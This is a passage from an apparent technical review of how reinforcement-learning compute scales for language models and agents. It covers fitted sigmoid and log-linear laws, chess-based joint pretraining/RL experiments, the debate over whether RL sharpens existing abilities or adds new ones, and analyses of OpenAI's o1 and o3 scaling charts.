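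log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Here k(N) is the learning efficiency of a model with N parameters, and E(N) sets its starting level. A model of size N₀ has half the maximum efficiency K_max, a model three times that size has 75%, and a model nine times that size has 90%. Larger models learned more from each unit of compute, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. At small budgets the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter model because it could be updated more times with the same compute. A fit on the smaller models predicted the efficiency of the largest.

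This law has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to contradict the sigmoid. The sigmoid reduces to this law at high compute if A is set to 1, but the 100,000-hour run levelled off near 0.65. The straight line held while scores were still rising quickly, so it describes that stretch reasonably well but predicts final scores poorly. The same team repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models and got equally good fits, with lower scores.

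Checkable problems are expensive to make, so it is useful to know how often a model can reuse them. The researchers fixed the total number of problems a model saw, counting repeats, and varied how many were different. Showing each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but showing each one 100 times led to overfitting. In mathematics, a developer short of problems can therefore use considerably more compute by repeating the ones it has.

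However, the gains were mostly limited to mathematics. Scores rose on mathematics tests ranging from easy to hard but improved only marginally on a programming test, and the larger models' scores fell on logic puzzles.

### Game-playing agents

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The study is a useful check on whether RL in general scales predictably, but it cannot show what RL adds to a base model because it did not use a pretrained language model.

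Training compute predicted agents' performance to some extent. The Google DeepMind team rated agents by Elo, the chess rating system, with the higher-scoring agent on the same game level counted as the winner. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so each agent would beat one trained on a tenth of the compute about four times in five. Predictions at ten times the fitted compute were off by about 6 percentage points in win rate. At a hundred times, they overestimated the win rate by about 11 points in both games.

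Elo has no upper limit, so this straight line is compatible with a pass rate that levels off. The team's forecasts were much worse when they used the average game score. In one stretch of Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one as compute grew. The agents were then switching from fighting, which they had learned first, to entering a dungeon, which gave more reward. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law can cover all RL environments, because progress depends on how the rewards in each one interact.

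### Curves for coding agents

Khatri and colleagues did a joint run on mathematics and code. The programming curve had a ceiling of 0.615 and a much lower B, 1.09, so it approached that ceiling more gradually. The programming problems were self-contained and had unit tests, and the researchers left multi-turn agents to future work.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, examined such forecasts outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems, with and without some programming problems, and fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line to the results against the logarithm of compute. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but erratic for coding and planning. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range and separated only when training continued to nearly twice the compute. At that point, the model trained on mathematics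 alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the results of the model trained on the mixture flattened. A steady rise on a logarithmic axis, as in OpenAI's published graph for o1, is therefore no evidence against a ceiling.

The closest study to real software work is He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters as agents in several domains, including repairs to real code repositories, and asked what kind of additional data helps. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the success rate, and they fitted a separate power law to each kind of data. These are the exponents for the 8-billion-parameter model on software repair, together with the share of the removable loss that one doubling takes away:

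| What doubles | Exponent | Removable loss taken away |
|---|---|---|
| Different environments | 0.39 | 24% |
| Different tasks | 0.24 | 15% |
| Attempts at the same task in the same environment | 0.10 | 7% |

Most of the value of new environments came from new repositories. With compute held fixed, replacing 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

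This changes how to read the curve from Khatri and colleagues, whose runs add compute by repeating the same problems. That is the least productive of the three directions in the table, so the curve for a run that keeps adding new repositories might flatten later. The result from He and colleagues also conflicts somewhat with the finding that reuse is harmless up to 25 times, perhaps partly because their runs repeat tasks more. Even with 10,240 different tasks, each appeared in about 25 environments, with eight attempts in each.

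Their experiments were small, though. The largest budget in their compute experiments was about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute in the earlier illustration, and the software environments came from only 11 repositories. They claim to have established the ranking of the exponents, but not their exact values. They also fit curves to amounts of data, so the study does not estimate a compute ceiling for coding agents.

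*EdgeBench* (2026) reports smooth sigmoid curves for five frontier models, averaged over 134 tasks. These resemble reinforcement-learning scaling curves, but they measure the return on inference compute. The horizontal axis is the time a finished model spends working on a task, during which its parameters stay fixed.

### Whether the ceiling belongs to the method, the tasks or the base model

The experiments show that all three can change the ceiling, A. Method matters because longer attempts and larger batches raised A with the same model and problems. The base model matters because Scout's ceiling was 10 points higher than the smaller model's under much the same recipe. Size accounts for only part of the base model's effect. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama peaked at about 50% and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen at about 59% after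 the same RL on the same problems. How much a better model helps also depends on the reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised success on a travel-planning task by 15.8 points under one reward design and 7.1 points under another.

For coding, the tasks may matter most. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used two AI models to audit SWE-Gym, a widely used collection of GitHub repair tasks, and confirmed each suspected error by running an alternative fix. In their sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, for instance because it called a function that the task description never mentioned. Among the tasks the model sometimes solved, the figure was 20%. The never-solved,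 faulty tasks made up 11% of the sample. On a test set with the same mix, even a perfect programmer would score only about 89% without guessing the hidden requirements, and on a graph that ceiling would look just like a limit of RL.

When Zhang and colleagues trained on audited tasks of matched difficulty, scores on two separate software-repair benchmarks rose by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Simply dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. Each run had only 80 updates, about 10,000 attempts, so the experiment shows that correct grading helps but not how much it would improve a longer run.

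A stricter version of the base-model explanation holds that RL can only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues often found that RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024, as this view predicts. On a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, however, RL raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that for agents using tools, the RL-trained model's lead over the base model widens as the number of attempts grows. Neither result proves that RL created a new skill, because Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making very rare strategies more common can produce such gains. Whether a skill is new or was only very rare may matter little in practice, since an engineer can't use a strategy that turns up once in ten thousand attempts until training makes it common.

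The fitted ceiling is best read as specific to one model, one recipe and one set of tasks. Khatri and colleagues state that their equation holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, and developers can change both.

### What would have to hold for long coding tasks

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems that a model answers in a single attempt of a few thousand tokens. The experiments also use modest compute by industry standards. The 4,864 chips in Microsoft's largest RL job would use 100,000 chip-hours in less than a day. On other tasks and in larger runs, pass rates will probably still rise and then level off, because any pass rate has an upper limit, but the specific numbers will hold only if several other things stay the same.

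Training an agent on longer attempts would take more compute. The standard recipe reached its midpoint after about 2,500 GPU-hours with attempts of at most 14,000 tokens. With attempts of a million tokens each, the midpoint for the same small model would move to about 180,000 GPU-hours, not counting time spent waiting for tests to run. This estimate assumes that the agent would need the same number of attempts, which is doubtful when one pass/fail result covers hundreds of decisions.

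The base model must also succeed often enough to give the updates something to reinforce, and developers need a continuing supply of new repositories with tests that accept correct work. Developers may run out of money before they run out of compute. He and colleagues estimate that buying new repositories stops being the best use of a budget once each costs more than about $40, and think one with a working test set-up probably costs more.

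Finally, progress on held-out tasks like those used in training has to carry over to the work developers care about. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out training problems were still rising. Similarly, a model could improve steadily at repairing code repositories while making little progress at diagnosing why a training run has stalled.

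## Experiments that vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together

Experiments on a fixed base model show what extra RL does for that model, but not whether the same compute would have achieved more in pretraining. To find out, researchers have to pretrain many base models with different amounts of compute, then run RL on each for different lengths of time. That is too expensive with large language models, so the evidence comes from small models in artificial domains, where researchers also know exactly what the pretraining data contained.

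### A chess model trained in the usual stages

Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. They wrote each move as four tokens (the piece, its start square, its destination and a flag for cases such as check), and the longest runs used about 52 billion tokens. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to reason by writing out several possible continuations before choosing one. In RL, the models trained on puzzles with only one correct line of play. The reward was 1 if the model found every move in the line and 0 otherwise.

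The joint experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL at four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Each RL run lasted 1,000 to 5,000 updates. The researchers deleted every pretraining game that passed through a puzzle's starting position, so the models could not have memorised the answers from those games. Developers can rarely rule out such memorisation for a model pretrained on the web.

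### The joint scaling law

The main result is a formula for pass@1 after RL, fitted on puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the top of the range tested, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The second term adds a fixed amount, g, for each tenfold increase in RL compute above that level and subtracts g for each tenfold decrease below it.

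Models with lower pretraining loss had better results after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and −0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The increment g also grew with pretraining. In refits that each left out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The published coefficients give the following pass rates for three illustrative losses:

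| Pretraining loss | Pass@1 after 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL | Pass@1 after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain per tenfold increase in RL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% | 14% | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 17% | 24% | 3.8 |
| 0.45 | 32% | 43% | 5.4 |

A fall in loss from 0.55 to 0.45 triples the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, even though it raises the typical probability given to the correct token only from 58% to 64%. In each case, a model with a loss 0.05 lower has a higher pass rate even with a hundredth of the RL compute.

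Each further reduction in loss takes much more pretraining compute, though. According to the team's fit to its pretraining runs, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 requires multiplying compute by roughly 6, and lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 requires multiplying it by roughly another 30, because the loss is approaching a floor of about 0.41.

Better pretraining also seems to raise the performance level at which RL stops helping. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate this ceiling with the sigmoid law. Across ten of them, the estimated ceiling ranged from 12% to 47%, and lower pretraining loss was associated with higher ceilings.

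To check the result outside chess, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and saved 14 versions of it at points from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Each version then went through the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. The versions with more pretraining scored higher at the same RL compute and improved faster as RL continued. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to chess. But the team used only one model size, so they could not test the effect of size or find the best split of compute between pretraining and RL.

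### Why the straight line cannot reach frontier budgets

The formula has no upper limit, so it can predict impossible pass rates above 100%. With pretraining loss at its floor, the coefficients give a pass rate of 68% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and about 7 more points for each further tenfold increase. The predicted pass rate exceeds 100% at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, only a quarter of the pretraining compute of the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model described earlier. Larger models trained on more tokens would have a larger g, so their predicted pass rates would exceed 100% with less RL compute.

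Shen and colleagues chose a straight line because most of their runs ended before levelling off. They derive it as an approximation to the middle of the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope changes along its length, so g depends partly on where on the curve a run was. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models had slopes close to zero because they already solved nearly everything. Someone who fitted the law only to those puzzles might conclude that better base models gain less from RL.

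The law also gets less accurate outside the sizes used to fit it. Its typical error was 1.9 points when the researchers predicted single runs left out of the fit, but 4.8 points when they left out and predicted all the 680-million-parameter runs, even though the next size down was only 3.4 times smaller. Frontier models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than those 680-million-parameter models.

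### How the best split changes with the budget

For each total compute budget, the researchers looked for the split between pretraining and RL that gave the highest pass@1. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, a longer pretraining run helped more than starting RL early, but as budgets grew, additional pretraining helped less and RL became the better use of compute.

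Part of this rise comes from holding the model's size fixed. Beyond some point, a 20-million-parameter model learns little from more games, so most additional compute is wasted unless it goes to RL. A developer with a larger budget would normally train a larger model. When the team used its law to choose the model's size as well, the best RL share rose more slowly, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. This trend is more relevant to a laboratory, although it comes from the fitted law, which assumes that the gains from RL never level off.

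The 28% RL share also depends on counting 10N FLOP per token; at 8N, the same RL would be about 24% of the total. Small errors in the split between pretraining and RL matter little, because pass@1 barely changes near the best allocation. The best balance between model size and pretraining tokens was also close to the best balance for pretraining alone, so planning for RL did not require an unusual base model.

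The results were different for pass@16. In the larger models it stayed almost flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, while additional pretraining raised it. A developer who could easily check 16 attempts and keep the best one would therefore often do better with more pretraining. The dispute over sharpening and discovery starts from this difference between the two measures.

### The evidence for sharpening

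*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The starting models were base models for mathematics and already fine-tuned models for programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

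Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They conclude that RL made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that it made some solutions disappear. Distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

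If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance on every problem in a test, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. Suppose RL then raises the chance to 90% on three fifths of the problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the rest. Pass@1 rises to 54% and pass@256 falls to 69%, although almost anyone would prefer to use the RL-trained model over the base model.

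Pass@k totals are also limited evidence of whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that, after RL, the model could solve a fair number that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it stopped solving an even larger number, so the gains didn't show in the total. The base model may also have been able to solve some of the new problems, but rarely, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

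Chess allows a more direct test of whether RL only sharpens a model, because the probability of every legal move can be measured. If RL only sharpened the model, it would raise all those probabilities to the same power and rescale them, so that favoured moves gained at the expense of the others. Shen and colleagues found that the best-fitting power closed only 17% of the gap between a 50-million-parameter model's move probabilities before RL and after 750 RL updates.

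On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of a correct move that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already favoured. The gains from lifting correct moves and the losses from reinforcing wrong ones roughly cancel in pass@16, which would explain the flat curves.

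### The evidence for discovery

The clearest evidence that RL can add to a base model's abilities comes from tasks the model could not have practised. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up functions that transform strings of letters, such as one that reverses a string. They gave the functions meaningless names and hid the definitions once the model had learned them. They then tested whether RL could teach the model to apply one function to the output of another.

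According to Leon Ericsson's summary, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), RL on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. Adding some problems with two nested functions did, and the model then improved on much deeper combinations it had never seen in training. Repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own correct answers to such problems did not have this effect. On problems with one function, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, much as Yue and colleagues observed. With three or more functions, the RL-trained model stayed well ahead. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier negative results came from testing on tasks where the base model already did well.

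The skill of combining functions carried over to a different task, building an arithmetic expression that equals a target number, as long as the model already had the basic skills for that task. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model pretrained on chains of symbol-rewriting rules. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even when given far more attempts.

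Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic result, on programming tasks, in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted an old computer game, Manufactoria, in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for it so that the pretraining data could not contain solutions in that language. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle.

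Ordinary RL failed because every attempt scored 0. Partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed helped for about 100 updates, but then progress stalled, with almost no program passing every test. Training then continued with pass/fail rewards. The model spent about 450 more updates below a 1% success rate, then improved abruptly until it solved the whole family.

A forecast based on the first 400 updates with pass/fail rewards would have predicted no gain from the compute. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that RL can only reinforce answers the base model already gives at a practical rate. But it required a reward that the researchers designed for the purpose, and the trained models still did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution from those in training. *OMEGA* (2025) ran similar tests on mathematics problems and also found accuracy close to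 zero after RL in most cases that needed a new strategy.

### When reinforcement learning adds abilities

The two sets of results mostly come from problems of different difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling pretraining, mid-training and RL. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 steps to solve. They then trained the models with RL on problems of different lengths and measured pass@128, counting an answer as correct only if every step was right.

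| Test problems | Position relative to pretraining | Effect of RL on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 steps | Covered by pretraining | None, although pass@1 rose |
| 11–14 steps | Just beyond it; the base model sometimes succeeds | Rose after RL on 11–14-step problems |
| 15–20 steps | Far beyond it; the base model almost never succeeds | Also rose after RL on 11–14-step problems |

The largest gain was 42 points. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably produce such gains, which fits the information argument about task difficulty.

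A second experiment varied what pretraining covered. The models saw long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and only two-step problems in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the longer reasoning did not transfer to it, even after RL on both settings. With 1%, it transferred even to 20-step problems. Pretraining therefore had to supply the basic skills, but RL could build longer solutions from them after very little pretraining data.

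It is unclear how much of the combining skill models also need to learn before RL. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL on problems with three to five parts did not help models that had the separate skills but had never seen them combined. RL worked well once the models had been fine-tuned on a few two-part examples. The paper notes the tension with the result from Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions through RL alone. One possible reason for the difference is that Yuan and colleagues included two-part problems in RL, which a model can sometimes solve by chance, while problems with three to five parts may have been too hard to start with.

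The studies agree more closely on which tasks to train on. *OMEGA* found that practising two mathematical skills separately rarely enabled a model to use them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills helped much less with combined tasks. For research engineering, this suggests that separate exercises in writing data loaders and reading error logs would not replace practice on whole experiments.

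### Longer training and more attempts

Another possibility is that the early studies stopped RL too soon. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that RL first concentrates on solutions that already work, which narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and only later explores enough to widen it. NVIDIA's ProRL project tested longer training. Sun and colleagues cite it as evidence for discovery, because the longer training improved a model on letter puzzles where the base model had done poorly.

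But *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model stopped improving after about 3,000 updates and then got worse at mathematics. It began improving again when the researchers raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. A solution with a 0.5% chance of appearing in any one attempt is absent from 92% of groups of 16 attempts, but from only 8% of groups of 512. Training with small groups can therefore keep strengthening common solutions while rare ones become less likely.

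The larger groups nearly doubled the rate at which the chips generated text, so the gain did not depend on a longer training time. Khatri and colleagues saw little effect from raising the number of attempts from 16 to 32, but that increase is too small to find many more rare solutions. At least some apparent ceilings in RL therefore come from how developers use the compute.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave a model guidance from a teacher on problems at or beyond its limit before running RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose. The result is useful in practice but is weaker evidence about RL itself, because the teacher may have supplied the new abilities.

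### What the dispute means for allocation

The controlled experiments suggest that RL can combine basic skills into new ones on tasks slightly beyond the base model's reach, but only sharpens existing abilities on tasks the model already handles. If RL could only sharpen existing abilities, new ones would require more pretraining. To the extent that it can combine skills, pretraining needs to cover the basic ones broadly, and more of the remaining compute can go to RL on tasks that combine them.

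Zhang, Neubig and Yue also divided a fixed budget between mid-training and RL, training on problems of 11 to 14 steps in both stages. On new problems of that length, putting 20% of the budget into RL gave the best pass@1. On problems of 15 to 20 steps, putting 80% into RL worked better, and combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8 points. The best split therefore depended on how far the test problems were from the training data. The budget excluded the original pretraining run. With that run included, RL made up only about 7% of total compute even in the RL-heavy version.

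This makes a single best RL share unlikely. The chess law gives 20 to 28% for one domain, where the pretraining data and RL tasks concern the same game. A general language model also needs knowledge that practice on chess puzzles or repository repairs could not supply, which might lower its best share. Chess also has a much smaller vocabulary and far fewer rules than programming, so a small model can quickly get close to its pretraining floor, which might have raised the share found for chess.

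### Why pass@1 matters more on long tasks

Most of these experiments used problems that take a few steps. In a long agentic task, small improvements in the reliability of each step compound. If a task has n steps that each succeed with probability q, and any failure ruins the attempt, the chance of success is qⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 249 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.0003% |
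| 99% | 82% | 37% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

The last column uses the median number of turns in Microsoft AI's software-engineering attempts. At that length, increasing the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would raise success on the whole task from 8% to 78%, though the increase would look trivial on a test of single steps. A user of the less reliable model would need about 18 full attempts for a 78% chance of at least one success, and would then have to identify the successful one. Identifying it may be easy when a test suite can check the result, but running that many attempts is expensive when each includes training a model.

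The calculation also weakens the distinction between sharpening and discovery. If a base model succeeds half the time on each of a task's 20 steps, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so even pass@1024 would be about 0.1%. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. RL has only sharpened the model's existing skill at each step, but the model can now complete a task that no realistic amount of sampling would have solved with the base model.

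RL could not start from the full task in this example, because successes would be far too rare to learn from. The developer would need shorter tasks, partial credit or mid-training first. The formula also exaggerates the effect for many real tasks, since an agent that runs its code can notice a mistake and fix it. Chess puzzles fit the formula better, because one wrong move ends the attempt. Even on these puzzles, RL mainly led models to consider more alternatives without looking further ahead. After 1,000 updates, the 50-million-parameter model's reasoning rarely contained a full four-move solution.

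There is still little direct evidence from agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and the original solved one that the RL-trained model missed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

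The comparison with imitation was clearer. A copy fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems solved only 73 questions. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that this copy could not, and missed only one that the copy solved. RL seems to have preserved or widened the range of questions the model could solve, and imitation seems to have narrowed it. But these questions involved two searches, far fewer than the hundreds of dependent steps in a piece of research engineering.

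## What the published o1 and o3 curves say about returns

Controlled experiments use small models or small budgets, so they cannot show how much capability RL compute has added at the frontier. The main public evidence comes from two OpenAI charts. The first appeared in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which announced o1. One panel plots o1's pass@1 on AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics contest, against training compute, and the other against inference compute. The second chart, from o3's launch in April 2025, extends the training curve to that model.

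Scores rise in roughly straight lines on both charts, but the compute axes are logarithmic. As Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out, this means each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

### What the axes measure

OpenAI left the numbers off the first chart's compute axes, although a later version labels relative compute. The o3 chart's axis probably counts only RL compute. Epoch AI reasons that the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that figure included pretraining. If it did, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on top of pretraining runs that had barely started.

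The curve starts at a score of 25%, so its slope leaves out the first gains from reasoning training. GPT-4o solved 9% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis claims, the score had already more than doubled by the start of the curve. Some of that rise may have come from fine-tuning on worked examples.

### Comparing the two slopes

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares the panels of the first chart. The score for o1 rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute, and from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute. The RL slope is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. The o3 chart gives a similar result, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over three tenfold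 increases for o1 and one more for o3.

The figure of 10,000 is approximate and depends on the shape of the curve. The table extends each set of readings with both a straight line and an S-curve from 0% to 100%.

| Curve | Observed change | Compute factor for 20% to 80%, straight line | The same, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL compute | 33% to 66% with 100 times more | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more | 7,400 | 4,500 |
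| o1, inference compute | 20% to 80% with 100 times more | 100 | 100 |

So 10,000 is a reasonable round number, though towards the high end. The two-to-one ratio between the slopes is more reliable than either slope alone, because both panels use the same contest and each slope depends partly on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. But the data are thin, because on a 15-question contest, going from 33% to 66% means solving ten problems instead of five.

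Ord makes two further checks. OpenAI's charts of score against answer length show o3 matching o1 with about a third as many tokens, and o3 had about ten times as much RL compute. Two-to-one slopes predict this, because ten times as much RL compute should be worth about three times (the square root of ten) as much inference compute. GPT-5 likewise matched o3 with about a third as many tokens on graduate-level science questions and on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real code repositories. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but that figure is estimated from the pattern itself, so the GPT-5 comparison does not test the pattern independently. The GPT-5 comparison is also the only one of these results that involves software engineering.

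Scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, also rise at roughly the rate of 20% to 80% per hundredfold increase in inference compute. Ord acknowledges that scores level off earlier or rise more slowly for some combinations of model and benchmark.

It is less clear why RL has the lower slope. Ord notes that it fits RL's low information per FLOP, but if RL only needed a fixed multiple of the compute, its curve would move to the right and not get flatter. The curve does get flatter if each update takes more compute as training goes on, which happens when answers grow longer. Suppose answer length grows in proportion to the number of updates. Total compute then grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more updates. If the score rises with the logarithm of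 the number of updates, the growth in answer length alone halves the score's slope against the logarithm of compute. Part of the poor return may therefore come from letting answers grow, which developers can limit.

### How 10,000 becomes a million

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord starts from the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Andy Jones's 2021 study of board-game programs and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI both suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so matching one GPT generation takes about a millionfold increase in RL compute.

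Because the estimate multiplies exponents, small errors in the slopes change it a lot. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference instead of twice as many, the multiple would be about 30,000. If the slopes were equal, it would be 1,000. The conversion from inference to pretraining is also less reliable than the comparison within OpenAI's chart, since it applies an exchange rate from other systems and tasks to reasoning models. The result is therefore stronger evidence that RL scaled less well than pretraining on these tests than evidence for any particular multiple.

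Scaling RL could still be worthwhile because RL compute started as such a small fraction of pretraining compute. In Ord's illustration, it rises from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3. This increases total training compute by only 9%, and achieving the same gain without it would require three times as many tokens in every answer. The next table continues the calculation.

| RL compute, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute, as a multiple of pretraining | Cost of the last tenfold increase in RL |
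|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times the previous total |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Until RL compute equals pretraining compute, a developer can increase RL compute tenfold without doubling total training compute. Beyond that point, total compute grows almost as fast as RL compute. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while training cost at most doubled. Repeating that growth from xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 chips, would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each.

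The October 2025 essay version, *how well does rl scale*, predicted perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase in RL compute before cheap scaling ended. The November paper said that increases of 10 or 100 times might bring "another jump or two". Both forecast that scaling RL will stop being unusually cheap, which is a weaker claim than that RL will stop working.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

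A reasoning model also writes much more than its predecessor. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tries to separate the gain from RL training from the gain from writing more. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6, and assumes that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 from it. He fits a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and reads off the score at the length Sonnet 3.6 used. The difference between that score and Sonnet 3.6's score is the gain from RL at a fixed length. Any further rise along the line comes from writing more.

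| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. In an earlier analysis of the same models for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg attributed about half the benefit to RL and half to longer reasoning. They compared Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off, but Sonnet 3.7's answers were still about twice as long. Ord's method adjusts for this difference in length.

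The percentages measure how much of the gain users have to keep paying for, not how much would have happened without RL. Suppose Sonnet 3.6 would have gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens. Then removing RL would eliminate the whole 34-point gain on MATH level 5, and removing the longer answers would eliminate 28 points of it. This assumption is probably close to true, since longer thinking helped the original GPT-4 so little, so the contributions of RL and longer answers overlap.

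The comparison also depends on which model Anthropic started from. If Sonnet 3.7 had a better base model or better fine-tuning, some of the apparent RL gain at a fixed length came from that instead. This would strengthen Ord's case that longer answers matter more, but it would make the effect of RL compute harder to isolate. Comparing successive reasoning models has the same problem, because released models include other improvements and outsiders rarely have versions that differ only in their RL.

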